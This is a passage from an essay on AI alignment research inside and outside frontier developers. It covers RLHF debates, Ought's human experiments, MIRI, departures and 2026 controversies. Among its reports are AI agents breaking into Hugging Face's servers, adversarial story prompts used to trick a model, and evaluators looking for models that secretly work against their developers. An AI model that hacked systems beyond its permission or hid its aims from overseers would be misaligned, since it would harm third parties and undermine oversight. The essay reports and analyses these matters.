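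Some people who had worked at OpenAI shared the broader concern. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher there, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that releasing GPT-3 and the API had drawn much more attention to large language models and created a somewhat competitive spirit. He thought OpenAI hadn't predicted this but could have, with some difficulty.

Christiano, who had left the year before, went further in the discussion that followed. He thought OpenAI had meaningfully sped up the arrival of powerful AI, and that this was a significant downside the organisation had not adequately considered. He wrote that many safety-minded employees had objected to particular decisions, and that these disagreements had contributed to many departures, though not directly to his own.

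Christiano also explained why colleagues had accepted this downside. In OpenAI's early years, people there often argued that computer chips would keep improving even if AI research slowed down. Someone who resumed later could then scale up very suddenly, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. In hindsight, Christiano thought this effect was real, and he guessed that it outweighed the extra safety research the few people in the field would have done if AI had advanced more slowly. But he thought other harms of faster progress were larger still, including that the field had less time to grow.

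Hilton defended OpenAI in his post, and Altman reviewed a draft. In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying that many of the post's claims were no longer true and that he no longer held many of its opinions. He also warned that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. Christiano thought almost all of the acceleration came from training more powerful models or from products that brought in money and excitement. Neither he, in his reply, nor Hilton, in the original post, singled out RLHF as the cause.

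### Habryka and Christiano on RLHF

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three months after Hilton's post. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users in January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then. That month Christiano published his defence of the RLHF work, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in the comments.

Habryka argued that RLHF deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success because it was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that RLHF would have arrived anyway. ChatGPT came long after GPT-3, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory he knew of that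 had built its own RLHF system.

Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use, worked as a conversational assistant and revealed progress they had not noticed. He believed a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was unconvinced by this example, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if someone had argued that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

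Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they discussed the size of the effect. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, but the two still converted that percentage into different amounts of time.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
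|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The investment and competition that followed ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano's lowest figure comes from his guess that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during his four years at OpenAI. At 0.3%, for example, that would be a little over four days. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so by his figures RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks. The team would be responsible for most of that only if nobody else would have developed RLHF in time for ChatGPT.

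Habryka was more worried about the number of companies joining the race than about the weeks. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AI laboratories and would make regulation harder. Neither man's estimate of time covers these concerns.

Christiano also argued that the benefits of RLHF, such as being able to study how it fails, outweighed the harm. Debate and related methods use the same technical parts as RLHF. He thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate what AI systems could do, and that progress would have been more abrupt when they found out. He compared deliberately keeping AI unhelpful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public would hate taxes more.

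One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and had done harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well. If the team brought RLHF forward by a year, it gave safety researchers an extra year to study the method and companies an extra year to sell it.

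### What the evidence can settle

The best available comparison is between two OpenAI models that customers could use in late 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. In tests Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. One user found text-davinci-002 clearly worse at conversation. The models may have differed in other ways, and text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show what OpenAI could have sold without any human judgments.

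In February 2023 Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's new chatbot for its Bing search engine, which had been hostile to some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that supervised training was not an adequate substitute for RLHF if a company wanted a product it could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. If RLHF is mainly useful for preventing embarrassing replies, as someone else suggested, tests of average quality would understate its commercial value. But Sydney was only one chatbot, and Branwen was guessing about how it was trained.

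Later research suggests that companies had alternatives, at least in principle. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method matched or beat ordinary RLHF at summarisation and short conversations. But its inventors had RLHF to build on and used the Reflection team's published comparisons, so we can't infer from their success how soon anyone would have found a substitute if the team had never existed.

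It is fairly clear that the team's methods made language models more useful and that OpenAI's products then intensified competition. Nobody has good evidence for how many days or months sooner dangerous AI will arrive as a result, and Christiano and Habryka both presented their numbers as guesses. Christiano's claim in 2023 that RLHF was not very important to the bottom line is in tension with his 2020 advertisement, in which he presented the commercial value of alignment as a reason to join. The two are consistent if OpenAI needed to fix GPT-3's behaviour but cruder methods would have done nearly as well, though OpenAI would then have needed his team less than the advertisement implied.

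Christiano thought the stronger charge against safety researchers at OpenAI was that they had helped train the language models themselves. Amodei, Brown, Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu all worked on the 2019 experiment, and all four also co-wrote the paper that introduced GPT-3. Radford worked on the experiment too, but his earlier work introducing this kind of language model at OpenAI had nothing to do with alignment, as one participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out. GPT-3 was therefore not a by-product of safety research, but some of the people who wanted capable language models for studying alignment also helped build them, which they could hardly have done at an independent institute.

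## Similar work outside frontier developers: Ought and MIRI

Outside OpenAI, the work closest to the Reflection team's was at Ought, a small San Francisco nonprofit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller. Ought tested whether people could split hard questions into easier parts, which amplification depends on. Christiano sat on its board and gave it money. MIRI also stayed independent, but it doubted that anyone could align the kind of AI OpenAI was building and wanted to work on something else. Neither organisation was a frontier developer, meaning one that trains AI systems at or near the state of the art.

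Ought is the closest thing to a comparison group for OpenAI's alignment work, but the two were not fully independent, because OpenAI staff advised Ought and took part in its trials.

### Splitting questions between people

Ought studied what it called factored cognition, in which a group solves a problem although each member sees only a small piece of it. In *Factored Cognition*, Ought wrote that the only concrete way it knew to turn deliberation into training data was to record people taking many small, explicit steps. A model could then learn these steps and repeat them on a larger scale.

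The project started slowly. By July 2018 Ought had built two prototype programs but had run only informal trials with one person at a time, and Ought (2018) admitted that it should have run trials with groups by then. It had a $525,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and wasn't looking for donations, but it was short of people. It had considered 117 potential recruits without hiring a full-time employee for any of its research or engineering vacancies.

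In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In most of them, the participants answered reading questions from the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Each person usually had 90 seconds to work on one small question, and could answer it or break it down further for others. Ought (2018) reported that December that a question one person could answer in five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they tried.

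Ought replaced the 90-second limit, which made participants frantic, with a limit on how much text they could read and write. It also added "oracles", participants with all the information and unlimited time. They answered the parts that could obviously be split further, so the others could work on the parts where this was in doubt.

In a second experiment, Relay, each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for the next, so nobody had to split the puzzle into parts. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles. They solved only four, partly because 15 of the puzzles received at most 40 minutes of work in total. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited time, and some passed on mistakes in their code that nobody noticed. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish failures caused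 by a lack of skill or another participant's mistake from failures caused by a problem that people can't split.

Stuhlmüller hesitated to draw conclusions, but said that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. Tasks with exact rules were easier to automate. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, wrote a program that stored people's steps and reused them. After people had worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the program could evaluate every other expression without help. Ordinary questions have no such rules, so people had to keep doing the steps themselves until a model could learn them.

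### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers by splitting up questions to having them judge experts' answers by the same method. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Producing an answer of any interesting complexity took an enormous tree of smaller questions. Judging is often easier than producing, and if an expert or a model can already give good answers, there is no need to rebuild them from small pieces. Judgments are also more useful for training because they can serve as a reward. A recorded demonstration gives a model something to copy but doesn't measure how bad an imperfect copy is.

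The new experiments resembled debate. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, about 100 words, of the critic's review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to make a false answer sound plausible. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question started a new contest, in which a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest and could ask further questions. The experts could not lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from, but they could mislead the judges in other ways.

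By October, more than 60 people were together spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought still hadn't shown that the method worked reliably. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as a debate follows only one line of argument.

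Ought had also hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts as they played. But most of what they found worked only for music reviews or for the rules of this game. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategy full-time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

### The last experiment with people

Ought (2020) published a simpler test that January. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and quotations. A second expert picked quotations to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. The main claim passed only if every step did.

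Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments.

| What the judges saw | Judgments | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 826 | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 344 | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| One step of a longer argument | 1,552 | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Rejecting every claim would have given the correct verdict 51% of the time, so the longer arguments helped. But Ought saw the data first, then chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates that worked best. Under three other rules, the verdicts from longer arguments were correct 67%, 59% and 55% of the time. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought called the method brittle, and said its data didn't show whether longer arguments were better than short ones.

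One false claim shows why a judge with little context can go wrong. The claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats". The critic meant that they were immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, because it mentioned that one of them was a college graduate and gave other signs of their age. But these details were scattered, and the second expert could not fit them into one short quotation. Bigger arguments might have solved this, but they would have taken many more hours of human work.

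Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 without having shown that factored cognition works on hard questions. The experiments couldn't show that it fails either, because a larger tree or a better strategy might always have succeeded. In October 2020, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* explained that the organization wanted to make good reasoning abundant and that "human work is too expensive" for this.

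In the second half of 2019, OpenAI was running experiments very similar to Ought's. Beth Barnes and Long Ouyang, who worked on OpenAI's human debates, also gave Ought regular feedback. OpenAI's trials led to the more important discovery, the obfuscated arguments problem, but Ought could have found it too, because the trials used no AI. Being at a leading laboratory made little difference to what either group could attempt in research with human participants.

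### From GPT-2 to Elicit

Ought used people rather than models in 2019 because it thought machine learning wasn't advanced enough for open-ended reasoning. But it also used OpenAI's GPT-2 to test how far off automation was, and Jeff Wu of OpenAI helped adapt the model.

In one test, the model split questions such as which role an actress played in *Finding Nemo*, where the question identified her only by another role. The program searched Google for each smaller question and combined the results, and it answered about 30% of the original questions correctly. In the other test, the model had to break estimates into steps, such as dividing the volume of a tiny frog by the volume of a cell to work out how many cells the frog has. The model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak evidence that training language models to split questions was promising.

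OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. Byun and Stuhlmüller describe a small task that shows the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. They gave each model two definitions with the matching words, then a third definition, "A person or thing that precipitates an event or change". GPT-2 continued with "A firestorm later", and GPT-3 with "Catalyst".

By then Ought was building Elicit, which at first helped people make and record forecasts. In December 2020, Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* invited people to try new features based on GPT-3. A user could give Elicit a few examples of a task, and it would repeat the task on thousands of publications. Elicit then became mainly a tool for reviewing scientific literature. It split a review into about ten subtasks, such as finding papers, summarising them and extracting the number of participants, and used language models for many of these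 subtasks. In 2022 about 1,500 people used Elicit each month, according to Ought's *Elicit*.

Ought still saw its work on Elicit as alignment research. It wanted developers to supervise the steps a system takes to reach an answer, because nobody can wait decades to find out whether a long-term forecast was right. A system trained only on results might also learn to produce whatever looks good. Elicit let users inspect each step it took to reach an answer.

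Renting a model had drawbacks. GPT-3's summaries of papers sometimes included findings that weren't in them. Ought was among the first customers to train GPT-3 on their own examples, which made the summaries more relevant but at first made this problem worse. Better training data brought misrepresentations down to about 10%, which Stuhlmüller, writing online, called unacceptable. He also recalled that OpenAI had long forbidden customers most of the interesting uses of chatbots. Outside researchers who wanted to study a conversational assistant in those years might have needed OpenAI's permission, while the Reflection team had the model itself.

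The dependence on OpenAI did not last. By early 2022, Cohere and AI21 were also selling access to language models, and EleutherAI, a group of open-source developers, was releasing models for free.

In January 2023 Ought returned to its original question with models in place of people. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) had a person look through a chain of model calls, find the step that was failing, and split it further or give it more information. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had kept to their treatment. These gains were much clearer than any in the human trials. But an expert could check the answers to these tasks, so the harder question of how to supervise a system that knows more than its overseers remained open.

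Ought later spun Elicit off as a company, which raised $9 million from venture investors, according to Ought's *Updates*. Ought was independent of OpenAI but still developed commercial products. It needed users to tell it which kinds of reasoning were worth automating, and had found that choosing a good task for pure research was about as hard as designing the method.

### Why MIRI stayed apart

Ought was waiting for better models, while MIRI thought better models of that kind were the problem. In 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that, as he understood it, MIRI's pessimism about prosaic AI came partly from a belief that doing something right is generally much harder than doing it at all, so developers who muddle through will fail. A research group with this view had little reason to practice aligning GPT-3.

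MIRI began its new programme in 2017, after what it called "recent changes to our overall picture of the strategic landscape". It continued its older mathematical work on agents alongside new projects that it said involved "a much greater reliance on hands-on programming work", and hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. One aim was to find new foundations for AI, designed from the start to be understandable and easy to align, as an alternative to the way developers train neural networks. MIRI needed engineers for this work, but it did not need an AI laboratory's models.

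In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, described the programme's purpose as "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. MIRI wanted to clear up enough basic confusion about intelligence and alignment before AI became catastrophically dangerous, which it considered "difficult, but possible".

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it deliberately decided to publish them, because a better understanding of intelligence might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI also thought its researchers would think more freely in private. If they expected to publish everything, knowing this risk might lead them to avoid promising ideas or stop to worry about the consequences of each one.

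In the 2019 interview, Christiano said that MIRI seemed to regard the difficulty of alignment as already known. He was not yet convinced himself, so he was not surprised that MIRI couldn't convince others. He expected developers to behave better if someone could show clearly that trial and error would fail. MIRI was the group most likely to look for such an argument, but its new policy of secrecy made it harder for outsiders to see or check what it found.

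In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had been pursuing since 2017 had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it MIRI's main effort. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority. Since most of the research remains unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were wrong, the problem was too hard or the team was too small. Nothing public suggests that the research failed for lack of access to large models, which MIRI's researchers had wanted to avoid building on.

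### Redwood Research and borrowed models

Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, did applied alignment research from the start. Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on OpenAI's amplification experiment, helped lead it. For its first large project, Redwood started with a language model that anyone could download, trained to continue stories, and tried to make sure that it never described anyone getting hurt. The researchers paid people to find story openings that tricked the system, then trained it on those failures.

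This was ordinary engineering with human judgments, much like OpenAI's work on summaries, a comparison Redwood's staff made themselves. They hoped to work out the practical difficulties of a method so that large developers could adopt it with little effort. Redwood's work shows that a nonprofit could do this kind of engineering by 2021, but it relied on experience that some of its people had gained at OpenAI. Daniel Ziegler had led OpenAI's 2019 experiment on language models, and Christiano was one of Redwood's most frequent advisers.

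### What independence cost

The theory and the experiments with people went ahead outside OpenAI. Ought struggled with the experiments because people were slow and inconsistent, which would have been equally true at OpenAI. Being outside did delay automating the same work, by perhaps one or two years. In October 2020, OpenAI's Reflection team was already training models to summarise long texts in parts, while Ought was still planning to add language models to Elicit. Ought began using GPT-3 within months and could train it on its own examples in 2021.

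A delay of that length matters more if powerful AI is close, and an insider could also learn how a laboratory works. But this case for joining is much weaker than the claim that nobody could have done the work elsewhere.

Even this estimate rests on very few cases. Ought had far less money than OpenAI, but it said in 2018 that its main shortage was people, and some of the people it might have hired were probably at OpenAI. Ought also chose to begin with human trials, and MIRI chose to avoid prosaic AI altogether. Because the three organisations differed in staff, budget and aims, nobody can say how much of the difference in results came from whether the researchers worked at a frontier developer. A fairer test would have moved Christiano's OpenAI team to an independent institute in 2017 with the same staff and budget, and with access to GPT-2 and GPT-3 as soon as they existed.

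## Departures, and where the theorists went next

Several members of the team later left OpenAI, and where they went gives some idea of what they had valued there. Irving went to another frontier developer and then into government, while Christiano returned to theory at a small nonprofit he founded. This is weak evidence, since people change jobs for many reasons and rarely make all of them public.

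### Irving and Barnes

At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment team, which according to LawZero worked on both general AGI safety and language model safety. DeepMind had large models and plenty of engineers, so he probably gave up little by moving except his daily conversations with Christiano. The move suggests that he wanted to be at a laboratory training large models, but that it didn't have to be OpenAI.

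When Irving moved to the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), where he became chief scientist, he still considered direct technical work critically important, but thought coordination was also important and had too few resources.

In 2026 Irving moved again, to help run Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines deep theory with alignment research done by AI systems. Resolution argues that this work requires a big organisation with a lot of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it raised $160 million in its first couple of months from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That is more than five times what Open Philanthropy committed to OpenAI in 2017, and more than OpenAI received from all its donors in its first three years.

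In 2017, a theorist who wanted a large computing budget more or less had to join a laboratory like OpenAI or DeepMind. Donors can now pay for that computing, but they can't buy access to a company's unreleased models. Resolution was looking for a chief operating officer whose duties would include building stronger partnerships with frontier developers.

Barnes, who had run the debates between people, founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. METR began as a project inside the organisation Christiano set up after leaving OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's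 commitment to safety* (2026).

Barnes and Redwood's Shlegeris had both worked on safety at OpenAI years earlier. Their organisations could now study material that OpenAI would once have shown only to its own staff, but they needed OpenAI's permission and got it after the damage had happened.

### Christiano goes back to theory

Christiano announced in early 2021 that he had left OpenAI, and he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). He had generally expected to return to theory eventually, and he thought OpenAI was not the best place for it.

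That spring Christiano gave two further reasons for leaving. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left, so staying was worth less to him and talking to people elsewhere was worth more. The departures had also disrupted how safety work was organised, so it seemed an unusually good time to change his team's management. He admitted that the second reason might be a rationalisation.

The remark about colleagues matches Irving's experience, since he had arrived at debate by talking to Christiano. Much of what OpenAI offered the theorists was the chance to work with each other. Any organization that hired enough of them could have offered the same, and OpenAI lost much of this advantage when people left.

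Christiano still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to apply alignment methods to the newest models, and considered DeepMind and Google reasonable alternatives. This work had kept him at OpenAI for four years. He didn't regret doing it at a lab, but he no longer wanted to do it himself.

We can't yet say whether theory was a better use of Christiano's time. In 2021 he gave even odds that someone could develop an algorithm that really looked on paper as if it should work for aligning powerful AI. He thought most people around him considered this unlikely but were excited for him to try. In October 2026 he put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. The two estimates are of different things, since an algorithm might exist without ARC finding it in time, but the later figure is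 still disappointing after five years.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Wiblin describes ARC's research as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. A backup with a 10% chance of working is well worth having if those methods are shaky, and Christiano thinks they are. He told reporters that RLHF is extremely difficult to scale and will probably break down at some point.

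### The departures that led to Anthropic

Amodei had risen from leading the safety team to vice president of research, and he set OpenAI's research direction with Sutskever. OpenAI announced his departure on 29 December 2020 in *Organizational update from OpenAI*. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project, which became Anthropic, that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

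Readers of the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* worked out who else had left. Their list included Olah; Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2017 experiment; and Amanda Askell, who had written with Irving about the need for social scientists. One reader took the news as a sign that OpenAI was more harmful than they had thought, but was waiting to see what Christiano and his team would do. Christiano soon announced that he was leaving too. Neither he nor Irving joined Anthropic.

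In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton tried to correct the impression that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. He pointed out that the Reflection team had seven members at the time of the split. In August 2022, four of them still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic.

One reader replied that this was literally true but misleading. The reader said that a substantial number of people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked in other roles, often as engineers. In the reader's account, these people disagreed strongly with OpenAI's leaders, probably mostly about safety, and Amodei took many talented engineers and researchers with him. Hilton had already excluded from his count research on the inner workings of neural networks, which Olah had led and most of which stopped at OpenAI after the split.

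Hilton's count shows that the people working on debate, amplification and human feedback did not follow Amodei as a group. But the reply matters more to the question of influence. Alignment researchers can only change how a company builds AI if its engineers and managers listen, and many of those willing to do so had just left. Christiano had spent four years earning the trust of people at OpenAI, some of whom now worked for a competitor. His effort wasn't wasted, since Anthropic also adopted RLHF and later let ARC test its models, but it no longer gave him or his successors the same influence at OpenAI.

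### The alignment team after 2021

Leike, who was at DeepMind when he worked with Christiano on the 2017 experiment, joined OpenAI and took over the alignment team, which grew quickly. Hilton estimated in August 2022 that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers and 100 capabilities researchers. Someone else in the discussion estimated that about ten full-time equivalents worked on safety, because they counted some of the alignment team's projects as capabilities research. One of the disputed projects was InstructGPT, which used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions.

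Leike and Sutskever went on to lead a larger effort called Superalignment, to which OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike said his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI shut the team down and spread its work across other research groups. Ryan Lowe had left that March, so by then at most three of Hilton's seven remained.

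Computing power is the most obvious advantage a frontier developer has over an independent institute. Leike's complaint therefore counts against the argument that alignment researchers should join a frontier developer, because they have to compete for that computing power with teams whose work brings in money. But Leike then joined Anthropic, so although he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, he apparently still wanted to work at a frontier developer.

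### Christiano on OpenAI's board

Christiano has had a vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board since September 2026, but he is only an observer on the board of the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC.

The OpenAI Foundation wrote in its announcement of the appointment that he "led alignment research at OpenAI" from 2017 to 2021. He was less senior according to earlier accounts, since Amodei was his manager in 2017 and Irving led the Reflection team until he left. The description is fairer as a claim about his ideas, since so much of the team's research started from them.

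From 2024 to 2026, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is still a senior technical adviser there, but he doesn't work on anything related to OpenAI or evaluate any company's models. Evaluating frontier models had been a large part of his government work, so the agency lost some of his expertise when he took on an oversight role at OpenAI.

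In his own statement, Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He believed that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require governments to coordinate at home and internationally. But he thought each frontier developer could do a lot by itself by improving its safeguards, slowing down when necessary, sharing its evidence about the risks and working towards common standards.

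This is a much more ambitious kind of influence than he described in 2018, when he hoped alignment researchers would take part in building powerful AI. As with Karnofsky's time on the board, the public will struggle to tell whether he succeeds. In October he spoke to reporters about AI safety in general but did not discuss particular OpenAI decisions. The following month he gave three public lectures, speaking only for himself, and argued that AI developers should probably slow down now.

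### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Within a month of Christiano's appointment, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were good examples of insiders trying to shape how a company builds AI. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on catching misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that AI models write down. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang and nearly 1,400 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development.

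OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI did not say publicly what else the three had done.

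The researchers gave a different account. In a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard for his firing, and only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied doing.

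In a letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI would have said so whether it meant it or not, and would have to do something more demanding to reassure its employees.

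Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence that OpenAI says it has. If the researchers did mishandle sensitive information, the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats internal critics. If they didn't, OpenAI removed them for doing what Christiano had hoped insiders would do. Either way, they immediately lost their access and most of their influence inside the company, and their colleagues still had to guess what was allowed. Any plan that relies on staff researchers has this weakness, because they keep their influence only as long as their managers trust them.

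The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which included Christiano. The public replies came from the company, so they don't show what the committee thought or did.

### Whether to leave

On 8 October, the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning behind today's AI systems, urged safety-minded researchers to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States had to win the race against China, and each American company's similar claim that only it could be trusted to win.

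Bengio had founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and people who left the companies could go there. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore had an interest in persuading people to leave, but he was also offering them a well-funded alternative with no shareholders, which Christiano and Irving did not have in 2017. The main danger in his advice is that the companies might carry on much as before with fewer people willing to object.

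Some researchers had already left. Joe Benton resigned from Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little effort on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Christiano had responded to the same pressure in 2017 by looking for safety methods that companies could adopt without falling too far behind. Benton concluded that somebody had to watch the companies from outside.

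The best current argument for staying is that AI companies depend on their staff. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now* that many employees want to do the right thing, and that executives fear employees will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. By this reasoning, someone who stays and objects has some power even without a board seat.

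Events in September 2026 partly support the argument. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning the same week Christiano joined OpenAI's board. Employees at several companies then pressed their executives for a pause, according to The Irish Times's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and the head of Google DeepMind quickly supported it.

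But it took a resignation to set this off. Employees who stay have influence partly because executives have seen others leave, so it may work best if some follow the advice to stay and others the advice to go. The executives had also promised very little. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and they feared that an agreement to slow down might break competition law or let Chinese companies overtake them.

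Some alignment work also exists only inside the companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A university philosopher can write about how an AI system should behave, but can't make those decisions for Claude. This gives theorists a clearer reason to join a company than OpenAI could offer in 2017, when its systems were playing video games.

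Outsiders are gaining more access to OpenAI for other kinds of work. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its models from inside the company. The organisations will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers.

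OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports but can't remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. METR's staff, who won't work for OpenAI, will see some of what the Reflection team could see in 2020, but OpenAI still decides how much.
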